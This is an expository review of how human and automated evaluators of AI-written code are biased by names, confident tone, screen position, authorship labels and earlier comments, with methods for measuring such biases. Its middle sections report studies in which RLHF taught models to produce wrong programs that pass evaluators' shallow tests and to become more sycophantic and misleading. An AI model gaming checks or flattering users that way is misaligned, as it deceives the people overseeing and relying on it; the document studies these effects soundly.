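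Programmers report that names mislead them. *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming* (2025) surveyed research scientists who write code and asked how often names caused misunderstandings or errors. Of 57 respondents, 32 said "sometimes" and 18 said "often". Names that did not reflect their purpose and generic names such as "data" and "temp" were among the most common complaints. Respondents could report only the misunderstandings they eventually noticed, and the survey covered scientific code in general, not specifically AI-generated code.

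Evaluators have good reasons to prefer clear names. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (2025) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which people understood code better when its names were made of full words than when they were of the other kinds tested. A team that has agreed on a naming scheme can also reasonably reject code that ignores it, because mixed styles make the project harder to search and change. In both cases the evaluator is judging maintainability. It would be a bias to judge whether a program gives correct results by how familiar or professional its names look.

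Clear names could make correctness judgements more accurate, since a reader who understands the code is more likely to notice a bug. Suppose clear names raise acceptance of correct programs from 70% to 85%. If acceptance of incorrect programs also falls from 35% to 25%, the names have helped evaluators tell the two apart. If it rises to 45% instead, the names have made evaluators more trusting. An experiment that measures only comprehension or general preference cannot distinguish these outcomes.

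Unlike length, familiarity depends on the reader. A compact one-line construction may look natural to one Python programmer and suspicious to another. In a mixed group of evaluators, opposite preferences can partly cancel out and appear as disagreement. A team that shares conventions will agree more, and its preference for a familiar style will be harder to notice.

Layout is easier to control than naming, because an automatic formatter can give two programs the same spacing and line breaks. Kabir and colleagues showed all their answers in the same visual format, but five of the 12 participants named format or appearance, such as highlighting and colours, as a reason for their preferences. Answers in the same font can also be organised differently, and one participant recognised ChatGPT's answers by their header, body and summary.

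Polished writing creates a similar problem in code review. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), people ranked AI-written review comments above human-written ones. The researchers acknowledge that this preference may reflect smoother expression rather than better insights. They propose having an AI polish the human comments before people rank them again. If the AI's advantage disappeared, style would be the likely cause. The study covers comments about code, but the same approach would work for AI-written programs and the explanations that come with them.

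Researchers have tested automated judges more directly, because a language model can score thousands of edited programs cheaply. Changing only a program's variable names, comments or formatting can raise or lower its score, even though the program behaves the same. Experiments found this in five programming languages, and judges were still affected when asked to write test cases before scoring. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also cites evidence that redundant code can sway automated judges, but cautions that much of the existing work covers isolated biases or single tasks. These results suggest which edits to try on human evaluators, but they do not predict how strongly or in which direction people will react, since people and automated judges can weigh the same features of code differently.

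## Confident tone and code trained to win approval

A chat assistant can describe the same function confidently, saying that it handles every case, or cautiously, warning that it may fail on an empty list. Confident wording is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model is right more often when it sounds confident. Evaluators who give it more weight than that are biased, and a developer who trains a model on their votes may teach it to sound confident.

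### Confident wording and missed errors

The clearest measurement of this bias comes from ordinary text. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested five language models of the time on summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words that a child would understand.

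Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, with instructions on the form to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Instructing a model to sound confident might also change how many errors it makes, so the researchers carefully labelled 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
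|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style. The gap was widest in assertive text, where crowdworkers flagged about one response for every eleven that the researchers flagged, compared with more than one for every two in uncertain text. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

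The researchers' rates are rough because the 300 responses were spread over five styles. The 12.5% and 24.6% amount to about 6 and 14 responses, too few to establish that the assertive text contained more errors. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis. But even if the true rates were equal, the crowdworkers should have reported as many errors in the assertive style as in the other, and they reported about a third as many.

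Hosking and colleagues also found that a rater's general impression of a response affects their ratings of its specific qualities. When crowdworkers were shown a response to a different request, they rightly marked it as irrelevant. They also rated it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. An evaluation form that asks separately about a program's correctness, efficiency and readability may have the same problem.

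### From text to explanations of code

The mechanism plausibly applies to code too, because noticing a confident tone is far easier than checking a program. The size of the effect does not carry over, because the crowdworkers were not programmers judging programs, and people evaluating code can often run it. A confident explanation should matter most where running the program reveals little, such as when judging its security.

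Studies closer to code do not isolate the effect of tone. Kabir and colleagues could not separate it from the other features of ChatGPT's answers. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues varied the content of comments about an assertion, but not how confidently they were worded.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compares three versions of an AI reviewer. Participants trusted it more when it explained its reasoning next to highlighted lines of code than when it gave no explanation. Explanations in ordinary review comments produced a smaller increase that was not statistically significant. The trust ratings do not show whether the reviewer deserved the added trust. None of these experiments kept a program fixed and changed only the confidence of its explanation, so the effect of tone on judgements of code is still unmeasured.

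### A model trained to pass two simple tests

In the examples so far, the feature that biases people's judgements was fixed before anyone voted. It is no longer fixed in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers adjust a language model until its answers score higher with a reward model.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. Their programming experiment used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They counted an answer as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. They first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions.

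Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the substitute rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, those that most of the starting model's programs could pass. The substitute's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full test suite's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was only 0.49.

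Wen and colleagues hired 20 evaluators, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept the 10 who did not cheat or work carelessly in a trial round. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. They judged solutions to 250 problems, written by models from before and after training, without knowing which model had written each one.

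After the model was trained to win approval, the share of its programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The share of evaluators' verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Less effort does not explain the change. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues point to three changes in the programs:

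- Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first.
- The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators found it harder to follow the logic and relied more on their tests.
- The trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

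In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let evaluators find the error easily. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Evaluators saw a problem and a program without a persuasive explanation, so confident tone played no part in this. The programs did not win approval by looking polished either, since they were harder to read. The evaluators' own tests were too easy to expose the errors.

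### The strength of the programming result

Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, but ten is a small sample. A test of whether their average error rate had changed gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the average increase per evaluator was close to the overall 14.4 points, this p-value implies a 95% interval from just above zero to about 29 points. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size, because if training had made no difference, at least nine of ten evaluators would move in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

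Such calculations account only for random variation from the evaluators, so they do not show whether a second training run or a different model would give the same result.

The larger problem is that training for the programming task used no human judgements. Wen and colleagues trained the model against a weak automatic test, which they chose because it resembled the way their evaluators worked, and then found that the evaluators shared its weakness. The result supports the claim that training against shallow checks produces programs that pass shallow checks. It is weaker evidence about reward models trained on real votes, which might be better or worse at identifying correct code.

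For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for passing all of a problem's tests and had evaluators judge its programs on 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the two-test reward. The weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to be responsible for the larger increase.

### Criticism and replication

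In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the experiment's code and argued that much of the effect may come from bugs. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that this setup was too unrealistic to show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

In the programming task, the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would explain why evaluators found them hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation, so this remains a hypothesis. If the comparison run had the same limits, they should have made its programs misleading too, which counts against the hypothesis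 as a full explanation.

The criticism weakens the other half of the study more. In that half, which tested persuasion, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. After training, the false positive rate rose by about 24 points, and Wen and colleagues found that the model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. But Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the story's opening, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in roughly 87% of cases.

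Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the choice of model or the prompt must also have mattered.

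Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is a fair defence of basing the reward on two tests, since evaluators in the pilot checked about that much, but it doesn't adequately defend cutting off the task description. A model that cannot read the whole problem has little chance of solving it, so winning approval for a wrong answer may be the only improvement it can make. Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper never mentioned these restrictions.

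No published study appears to have repeated the programming experiment with human evaluators and a stronger model. A stronger model might write fewer wrong programs, but their errors could be subtler. The false positive rate could therefore rise even as evaluators accept fewer wrong programs in total.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A small bias does limited harm in a single comparison. Suppose evaluators choose between two equally good programs, one with a confident explanation and one with a hedged one, and pick the confident one 55% of the time. The hedged program gets 45 votes in a hundred instead of 50.

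A reward model trained on many such votes learns to score confident answers slightly but consistently higher. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but the mathematics applies to any feature of an answer. RLHF usually maximises reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem is

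new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with higher rewards become more common, and the effect grows exponentially with β. If half of the starting model's answers sound confident and nothing else affects the reward, a difference of 0.2 has these consequences:

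| Optimisation strength β | Share of confident answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The evaluators' bias is the same in every row. It affects a single comparison once, but training repeatedly shifts the model's answers towards those the reward model scores higher.

Selecting among finished answers has a similar effect. In a method called best-of-N, the model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward. If the answers differ only in confidence, the selected one is confident 75% of the time with two candidates and 94% with four. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a difference of 0.002 would have the same effect as one of 0.2. In practice the answers also differ in quality, so a tiny preference for tone would usually decide only close cases.

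Shapira and colleagues also show that a feature becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is higher among answers that have the feature than among those that lack it. As β grows, the highest rewards dominate this average. A reward model can therefore score correct answers higher on average and still increase the share of wrong ones, if a few wrong answers receive exceptionally high scores. The change is small when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the feature, because there is little to reweight.

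The same formula explains how approval could rise in the programming experiment while correctness did not. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem, so all its programs are wrong, but 25% of them pass the two simplest tests. With a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing and β = 2, training raises that share to 71%. Evaluators who rely on equally simple tests would then accept 71% of the wrong programs instead of 25%. On a problem that the model usually solves, most programs already pass, so little changes. The model does not need to learn persuasion for this to happen, because training makes wrong programs that evaluators would miss more common.

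Training can also make a cue useless after evaluators have rightly come to rely on it. Suppose a model presents half its programs confidently and hedges on the other half, and that 70% of the confident programs and 40% of the hedged ones are correct. Tone is then useful evidence. If training makes the model present every program confidently without improving the code, only 55% of the confident programs are correct, but evaluators who learned from the old model still expect 70%.

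Evidence that this happens in practice comes mostly from text rather than code. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated as equally good. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a more direct comparison of the same model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language the paper tracks, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, became more common.

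The votes also show a bias towards sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with users above correcting them, and that the resulting training shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. A coding assistant trained on such votes might accept a developer's wrong explanation of a bug and write a fix for the wrong problem.

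The harm the bias does depends on how else the model can earn reward. If the model can solve the problem and correct solutions are rewarded, training can make its answers both more confident and more often right. When Chandna and colleagues gave their model the full story, it earned more reward by answering correctly. The risk is greatest on tasks too hard for the model to solve and for evaluators to check, because a wrong answer that looks right can earn as much reward as a correct one.

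## Screen position, authorship labels and earlier opinions

Length, comments and tone are part of what a model writes. Other cues come from the setting where an evaluator sees the code: its position on the screen, how soon it arrives, who supposedly wrote it, and what other reviewers have already said. Researchers can vary these cues without changing the code, so they can attribute any resulting change in judgement to the cue.

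### The top completion in Copilot Arena

Copilot Arena randomizes which model's completion appears on top, so developers would choose the top one about half the time if position had no effect. In 2024, after roughly 10,000 votes from 833 people, Arena published the project's first ranking and reported that 82% of accepted completions had been the top one. In the later paper, Chi and colleagues report 86%.

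A preference this strong leaves little room for quality to affect the choice. If one completion in every pair suited the developer better and was at the bottom in half the votes, developers must have inserted the worse one in at least 36% of votes, because they chose the bottom completion only 14% of the time. The true share is lower if many pairs were practically equal, and the early version of the tool had no option for a tie.

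Developers may choose the top completion out of habit, because its key, Tab, also accepts the single suggestion in an ordinary coding assistant. Chi and colleagues checked this by looking at decision times, which had a median of 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. They conclude that choosing the top one was not automatic.

But in six seconds a developer could also read the top completion, find it usable and choose it without looking at the other. Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When developers chose the bottom completion, they took longer if the two were more alike, as people do when they compare options. When they chose the top one, there was no such trend, which suggests that many of them had not compared the two closely.

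The top completion always has both the easier key and the earlier place in reading order, so the 86% measures their combined effect. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the bottom completion the Tab key for a random half of developers. Without such an experiment, the figure is a poor estimate of position bias on websites where evaluators see two programs side by side and click a button.

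### How position can reverse a ranking

Arena also reported how often two models of the time won in each position. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Votes won when on top | Votes won when at the bottom | Average, on top half the time | Average, Sonnet on top 40% and Flash 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% | 55.1% | 48.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 85% | 12.8% | 48.9% | 56.1% |

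The rates cover votes against all opponents, not just votes between these two. With balanced positions, Sonnet leads by about six points. If the software put Sonnet on top in only 40% of its comparisons and Flash in 60%, the averages would be

Sonnet: 0.4 × 86.7 + 0.6 × 23.4 = 48.7

Flash: 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 12.8 = 56.1

Flash would then lead by about seven points, although nobody's opinion of any code had changed. A smaller imbalance, with Sonnet shown on top 45.5% of the time and Flash 54.5%, would erase Sonnet's lead and leave the two models tied.

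Random placement prevents this when there are enough votes. Each model in the final data had at least 2,000 votes, so its share of top positions would rarely differ from 50% by more than two or three percentage points. With only 100 votes per model, chance imbalances in position would put Flash ahead about one time in ten.

Position bias makes the estimated differences between models too small, even when each model appears equally often in each position. In the ranking by Chi and colleagues, the best and worst of the ten models are 0.22 apart in Bradley–Terry strength, so the best should beat the worst about 55% of the time. Their ranking formula has no term for position. If being on top gave every completion the same boost in strength, enough for the top completion to be chosen 86% of the time, a real gap of about 0.46 would be estimated as 0.22.

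### Who takes the top completion

It is tempting to assume that a fixed share of voters always take the top completion and the rest judge on merit. Call that share f, and let q be the chance that a model wins among the voters who judge on merit. The model then wins

- f + (1 − f)q of its votes when it is on top
- (1 − f)q when it is at the bottom.

The difference is f whatever the model's quality, so every model should lose the same number of points when it moves from top to bottom. But Sonnet loses 63.3 points and Flash loses 72.2, which contradicts the assumption.

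The mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. If the early votes were spread evenly over the nine models and were independent, the 8.9-point difference between the two gaps would be about four times its standard error. The real uncertainty is larger, because some of the 833 people voted many times and each person has their own habits.

A constant boost in Bradley–Terry strength doesn't fit well either, because moving to the top multiplies the odds of winning by about 21 for Sonnet and about 39 for Flash.

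Sonnet leads Flash by 10.6 points in the bottom position but by only 1.7 in the top. Developers may accept the top completion whenever it is usable and read on only when it isn't, so a stronger model would win extra votes mainly when the completion above it is poor. This is a guess. Arena called the difference surprising but did not explain it, and the later paper gives no position rates for separate models. The two models may also have faced different opponents, because the software favoured pairs that responded quickly.

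The effect of position therefore varies with the code shown. A swap test, which shows the same pair in reverse order, would reveal how often a particular developer's choice depends on position, but Copilot Arena's ordinary votes cannot reveal this.

### Response speed

If a website showed each program as soon as it was ready, the faster model's program would appear first. The evaluator could start reading it while the other was still loading, and an impatient evaluator could vote before the second program arrived. A model's speed is a legitimate reason to prefer it as a coding assistant, but it doesn't show which program is better.

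Copilot Arena therefore waits for both outputs before showing either, as BigCodeArena does. Delay still affects the data, because a slow model also delays its opponent's completion, and longer waits lead to fewer votes. Chi and colleagues therefore chose fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds but left slower models with fewer comparisons.

When Chi and colleagues added response time to their ranking formula, slower completions did slightly worse (coefficient −0.17, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.00). Developers cannot have been reacting to the difference in speed, because both completions appeared at the same time. Slower completions may differ in some other way, or the result may be due to chance, since the interval reaches zero. Neither platform's votes can measure how strongly people would favour the faster model if they saw its output first.

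### Labels that name a machine

An experiment on authorship labels shows evaluators the same code with different information about who wrote it. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), 37 computer science students in a brain scanner reviewed 60 real changes that human programmers had made to open-source C and C++ projects. Before each change, the students saw a picture of its supposed author for five seconds. The picture showed a man, a woman, or a computer avatar that stood for an automated repair tool. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change, which altered fewer than three lines on average.

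The students accepted 78.0% of the changes with a machine label, 79.7% of those with a man's picture and 84.4% of those with a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept machine-written changes. However, their significance test compared all three labels at once, so it showed only that the rates were not all equal.

With about 570 decisions per label, chance could easily produce the 1.7-point gap between the machine and male labels. Most of the overall difference comes from the higher rate for the female label. The machine label's rate is 4 points below the average of the two human labels, which is borderline significant by a rough calculation. Each change also appeared with only two of the three labels, so the rates come from partly different sets of changes.

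The students' descriptions give clearer evidence of a prejudice against machines. When asked afterwards to compare the machine-generated changes with the human ones, they made 23 remarks that the machine's changes were worse and 8 that they were better. Some called the machine's code more confusing or less readable. Only four of the 37 said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a change.

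Attitudes to repair tools were mixed. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) used eye-tracking and found that people reviewed code differently depending on its supposed source, yet were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool. Both studies predate today's coding assistants, and opinions of repair tools in 2020 may have little bearing on opinions of language models now.

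### Labels that disclose AI assistance

In more recent experiments, researchers name a human author and tell participants whether that person used AI. In *Research*, a working paper on the hidden penalty of using AI at work (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

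A reviewer may think less of an engineer without thinking less of the code, for example if they believe the program is good but the engineer deserves less credit for it.

For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review four pieces of code each. The software randomly assigned each piece a junior (Level 1) or senior (Principal) author, and added a sentence to the description saying whether AI had helped generate the code. Participants rated the code's quality, readability and security, and then rated the author.

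The AI sentence had no detectable effect on either set of ratings. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to +0.061. Butler and colleagues convert the earlier 9% penalty to about −0.28 on this scale, which is well outside the interval.

Reviewers rated the same code 0.15 higher when it was attributed to a Principal engineer, and they rated its author's competence 0.18 higher. The effect did not depend on the reviewer's own seniority. The author's title did not change how many comments reviewers left or how willing they were to recommend the author for a job.

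Familiarity with AI may explain the different results. Almost all of the Microsoft engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment, at a large Chinese technology company, only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Those who had not adopted it rated the supposed AI user 0.46 standard deviations lower, while adopters rated that person only 0.02 lower. But nobody assigned engineers to use or avoid AI, so adopters may have differed from the others before they started using it.

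The Microsoft result is weaker if many participants overlooked the sentence, and Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had noticed it. At least some had read it, since participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written responses when the sentence disclosed its use and in 7 of 236 when it did not.

They did ask participants for the author's level, and only 48.1% of the answers matched the title shown. Butler and colleagues think many participants thought they were being asked to estimate the level themselves, as one tester had in a pilot. But some may have missed the title. If half of the participants also missed the AI sentence, its effect on those who read it would be about twice the average. The interval would then extend to about −0.26, which only just excludes the earlier penalty.

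Neither experiment shows whether an AI label changes how well reviewers detect errors. Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues analysed ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs reviewers found. A label that makes reviewers suspicious could lower their ratings and still help them find more bugs.

### When a label is reasonable evidence

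It can be reasonable for reviewers to trust AI-written code less. Suppose that 80% of a team's human-written changes and 60% of its AI-written changes are correct, and that a quick reading turns up evidence that is three times as likely to appear when a change is correct as when it is incorrect. A reviewer should then be 92% confident that a human-written change is correct and 82% confident that an AI-written one is, even if the code is identical.

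When an experiment assigns authorship labels at random, the labels contain no information about the code, so any effect they have on judgements is a bias. The experiment doesn't show that relying on labels would cause mistakes at work, because that depends on how accurate the reviewer's expectations are. For example, a reviewer who learned to distrust an older model may judge a newer model's code too harshly.

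Reviewers should also discount AI-labelled code less as evidence accumulates. After a thorough test suite has run, the supposed author should make little difference to a judgement of correctness. If reviewers still mark down AI-labelled programs that have passed every test, their different expectations of AI and human code are a much weaker justification.

### The same labels on ordinary text

Some experiments with text use deliberately false labels to separate the label's effect from that of the writing. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had people judge rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Participants could not tell human text from AI text without labels. When labels were shown, they favoured text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, even after the researchers had swapped the labels.

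*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a similar test with literary style. The researchers showed 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. People showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards passages labelled as human-written. Thirteen language models used as judges showed a bias of 34.3 points in the same direction, so replacing people with models would not have removed the bias.

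But Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that authorship labels had no systematic effect on average evaluations of short fiction. In this preregistered experiment, 254 people each read one story of about 200 words that was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. The label did change how much work people thought the story had taken, and those who assumed more work enjoyed it more. People with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, but not one labelled as human-written.

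The label may matter less when a reader sees only one story, without a human-written alternative. That would not explain why engineers penalised the supposed AI user in the Python experiment, since according to the abstract they also evaluated a single piece of code.

These results make it plausible that an AI label can affect judgements of code, but their percentages cannot be applied to code because evaluators can run code to see whether it works, unlike a story. The labels should matter most for qualities that evaluators judge by impression, such as elegance or readability, and least where they have good tests. Hiding the label may not fully hide the author, since most participants in the Stack Overflow comparison could recognise ChatGPT's answers.

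### Comments from earlier reviewers

In most code review tools, each reviewer can see what others have already written. An earlier verdict may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. An earlier comment may also draw reviewers' attention to one kind of bug and away from others.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested how an existing review comment affects reviewers' attention. They asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed some of them a comment about a bug. The change contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers expected developers who saw the comment to find the similar bug more often and the different one less often.

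Spadini and colleagues found that the comment made no detectable difference for three of the four bugs they studied. The exception was a missing check for an empty (null) value passed to a method, which reviewers don't normally look for. Developers who had seen a comment about this problem were much more likely to find another instance of it, and no less likely to find the other kind of bug. The researchers conclude that existing comments work as helpful reminders rather than distractions.

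In a separate psychological test, about 70% of the participants showed availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. This suggests they were not unusually resistant to bias. However, their availability bias did not carry over into general distraction when they reviewed code.

However, the null results don't rule out fairly large effects. Even with all 85 developers split into two equal groups for every comparison, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of finding a difference only if a comment raised the detection rate from 50% to about 79%.

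The comments also pointed out real bugs. A misleading comment or a respected colleague's approval could have a different effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people anchor on an earlier verdict.

Observational data come closer to that question but cannot settle it. Spadini and colleagues describe a study by Thongtanunam and Hassan of tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was related to how prone a change was to defects, although other factors had stronger links. Reviewers may have followed one another, or they may have agreed because they saw the same strengths or flaws. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing reviewers the same AI-written program with a randomly chosen earlier verdict and checking whether they accept a wrong program more often after an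 approval.

### The order in which reviewers read a change

A code change often covers several files or sections. The ones a reviewer reads first might receive more attention, or shape how the reviewer understands the later ones. Spadini and colleagues summarise experiments in which Baum and colleagues varied the order of the parts of a change and found no substantial evidence that the order affected mental effort or review performance.

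Reading tests before the code they check seems to shift what reviewers notice. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) compared this order with others. Developers who started with the tests found more defects in the tests and the same number in the main code, but reported fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

A single count of defects in the main code would not have shown this trade-off. The trade-off also complicates comparisons between AI models whose changes include their own tests. If the review tool lists tests first for one model and last for another, evaluators may report more maintainability problems for the second model even when its code is no harder to maintain.

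## Measuring a bias: controlled edits, oracles and statistical adjustment

The effects of length, comments and tone are harder to isolate than those of an authorship label or screen position, because a model that comments more may also write better or worse code. Researchers can use three methods to separate these effects from the effect of code quality.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main weakness |
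|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled edit | Two versions of each program that differ in one surface feature | The effect of that feature on judgements | The edit may change more than the researchers intended |
| Oracle | Evaluators' verdicts on programs known to be right or wrong | How well evaluators tell them apart, and how readily they approve | Many qualities have no oracle, and oracles make mistakes |
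| Style adjustment | Existing votes, with the length and formatting of each answer | A ranking of models at equal length and formatting | It can take away credit for real quality |

### Changing one feature of a program

Suppose researchers want to know whether comments make people more likely to believe that a program is correct. They would proceed as follows:

1. Take programs that have comments and delete the comments from a copy of each.
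2. Verify that both versions behave identically.
3. Randomly choose which version each evaluator sees, or which side of the screen each version appears on.
4. Compare the judgements of the two versions.

The second step can be exact for ordinary comments. A parser turns code into a tree of operations and discards the comments, so it should produce the same tree for both versions. Edits that rename variables or rewrite a loop also need tests, including edge cases such as empty lists.

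The researchers should also check that the edit changed the intended feature and little else. Hosking and colleagues, who used hidden instructions to vary the tone of text, had a separate group rate how assertive and complex each response was. The instructions worked, but responses in simple language also tended to seem less assertive. The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

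Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison, but this can create a new difference between the answers being compared. If a model mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong, its remaining uncertain answers will contain fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals did not significantly change their conclusions. Deleting comments from a finished program avoids this kind of side effect.

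The third step allows two designs. In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator sees both versions and says which is more likely to be correct. The right answer is a tie, so any consistent preference is a bias. But an evaluator who sees two programs that differ only in their comments will probably guess the experiment's purpose. The other design hides the purpose better by showing each evaluator only one version of any program. Each evaluator should judge some programs with comments and others without, so that lenient and strict evaluators contribute to both conditions.

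In either design, the question should be about correctness, because preferring to maintain the commented version need not be a bias.

### How much 400 judgements can show

Suppose evaluators compare the two versions 400 times, must pick one, and choose the commented version 56% of the time. If comments made no difference, the expected share would be 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

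A result of 56% in 400 comparisons is 6 points from 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so z = 6 / 2.5 = 2.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.6% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the same 56% has a standard error of 3.5 points and z is about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. With 400, the 95% interval still runs from about 51% to 61%, so the bias could be tiny or substantial.

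Separate verdicts need more data. If evaluators give 200 verdicts on each version, approving 50% of the programs without comments and 56% of those with comments, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 5 points, so z is only 1.2.

These calculations assume that the judgements are independent. They are not independent if 20 evaluators make 20 comparisons each, because someone who likes comments will tend to choose them every time. If ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same evaluator and m is the number of judgements per evaluator, the effective number of judgements is roughly

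total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 400 judgements carry as much information about evaluators in general as 138 independent ones, and z falls from 2.4 to 1.4. If each evaluator gave the same answer every time, the 400 judgements would carry only as much information as 20 independent ones.

Programs cause the same problem. If all 400 comparisons use the same ten programs, two with unusually persuasive comments could produce most of the effect. An analyst can account for both sources of variation with a model that has evaluator and task effects:

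logit P(evaluator i picks the commented version of program j) = μ + u_i + v_j

Here logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), and μ is the average effect of comments. The term u_i is how much more or less than average evaluator i favours comments, and v_j is how much larger or smaller than average the effect of comments is for program j. The analyst assumes that the u values follow a bell curve around zero and estimates its width, then does the same for the v values. The margin of error for μ then allows for how much the results would vary with other evaluators and other programs.

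The simple calculation can still test whether comments influenced any of these 20 people. If comments influenced nobody, placing the versions at random would make every comparison a fair coin toss, even for an evaluator who always picks the left side. A z of 2.4 is therefore evidence that comments influenced at least some of the 20, but weak evidence about other developers.

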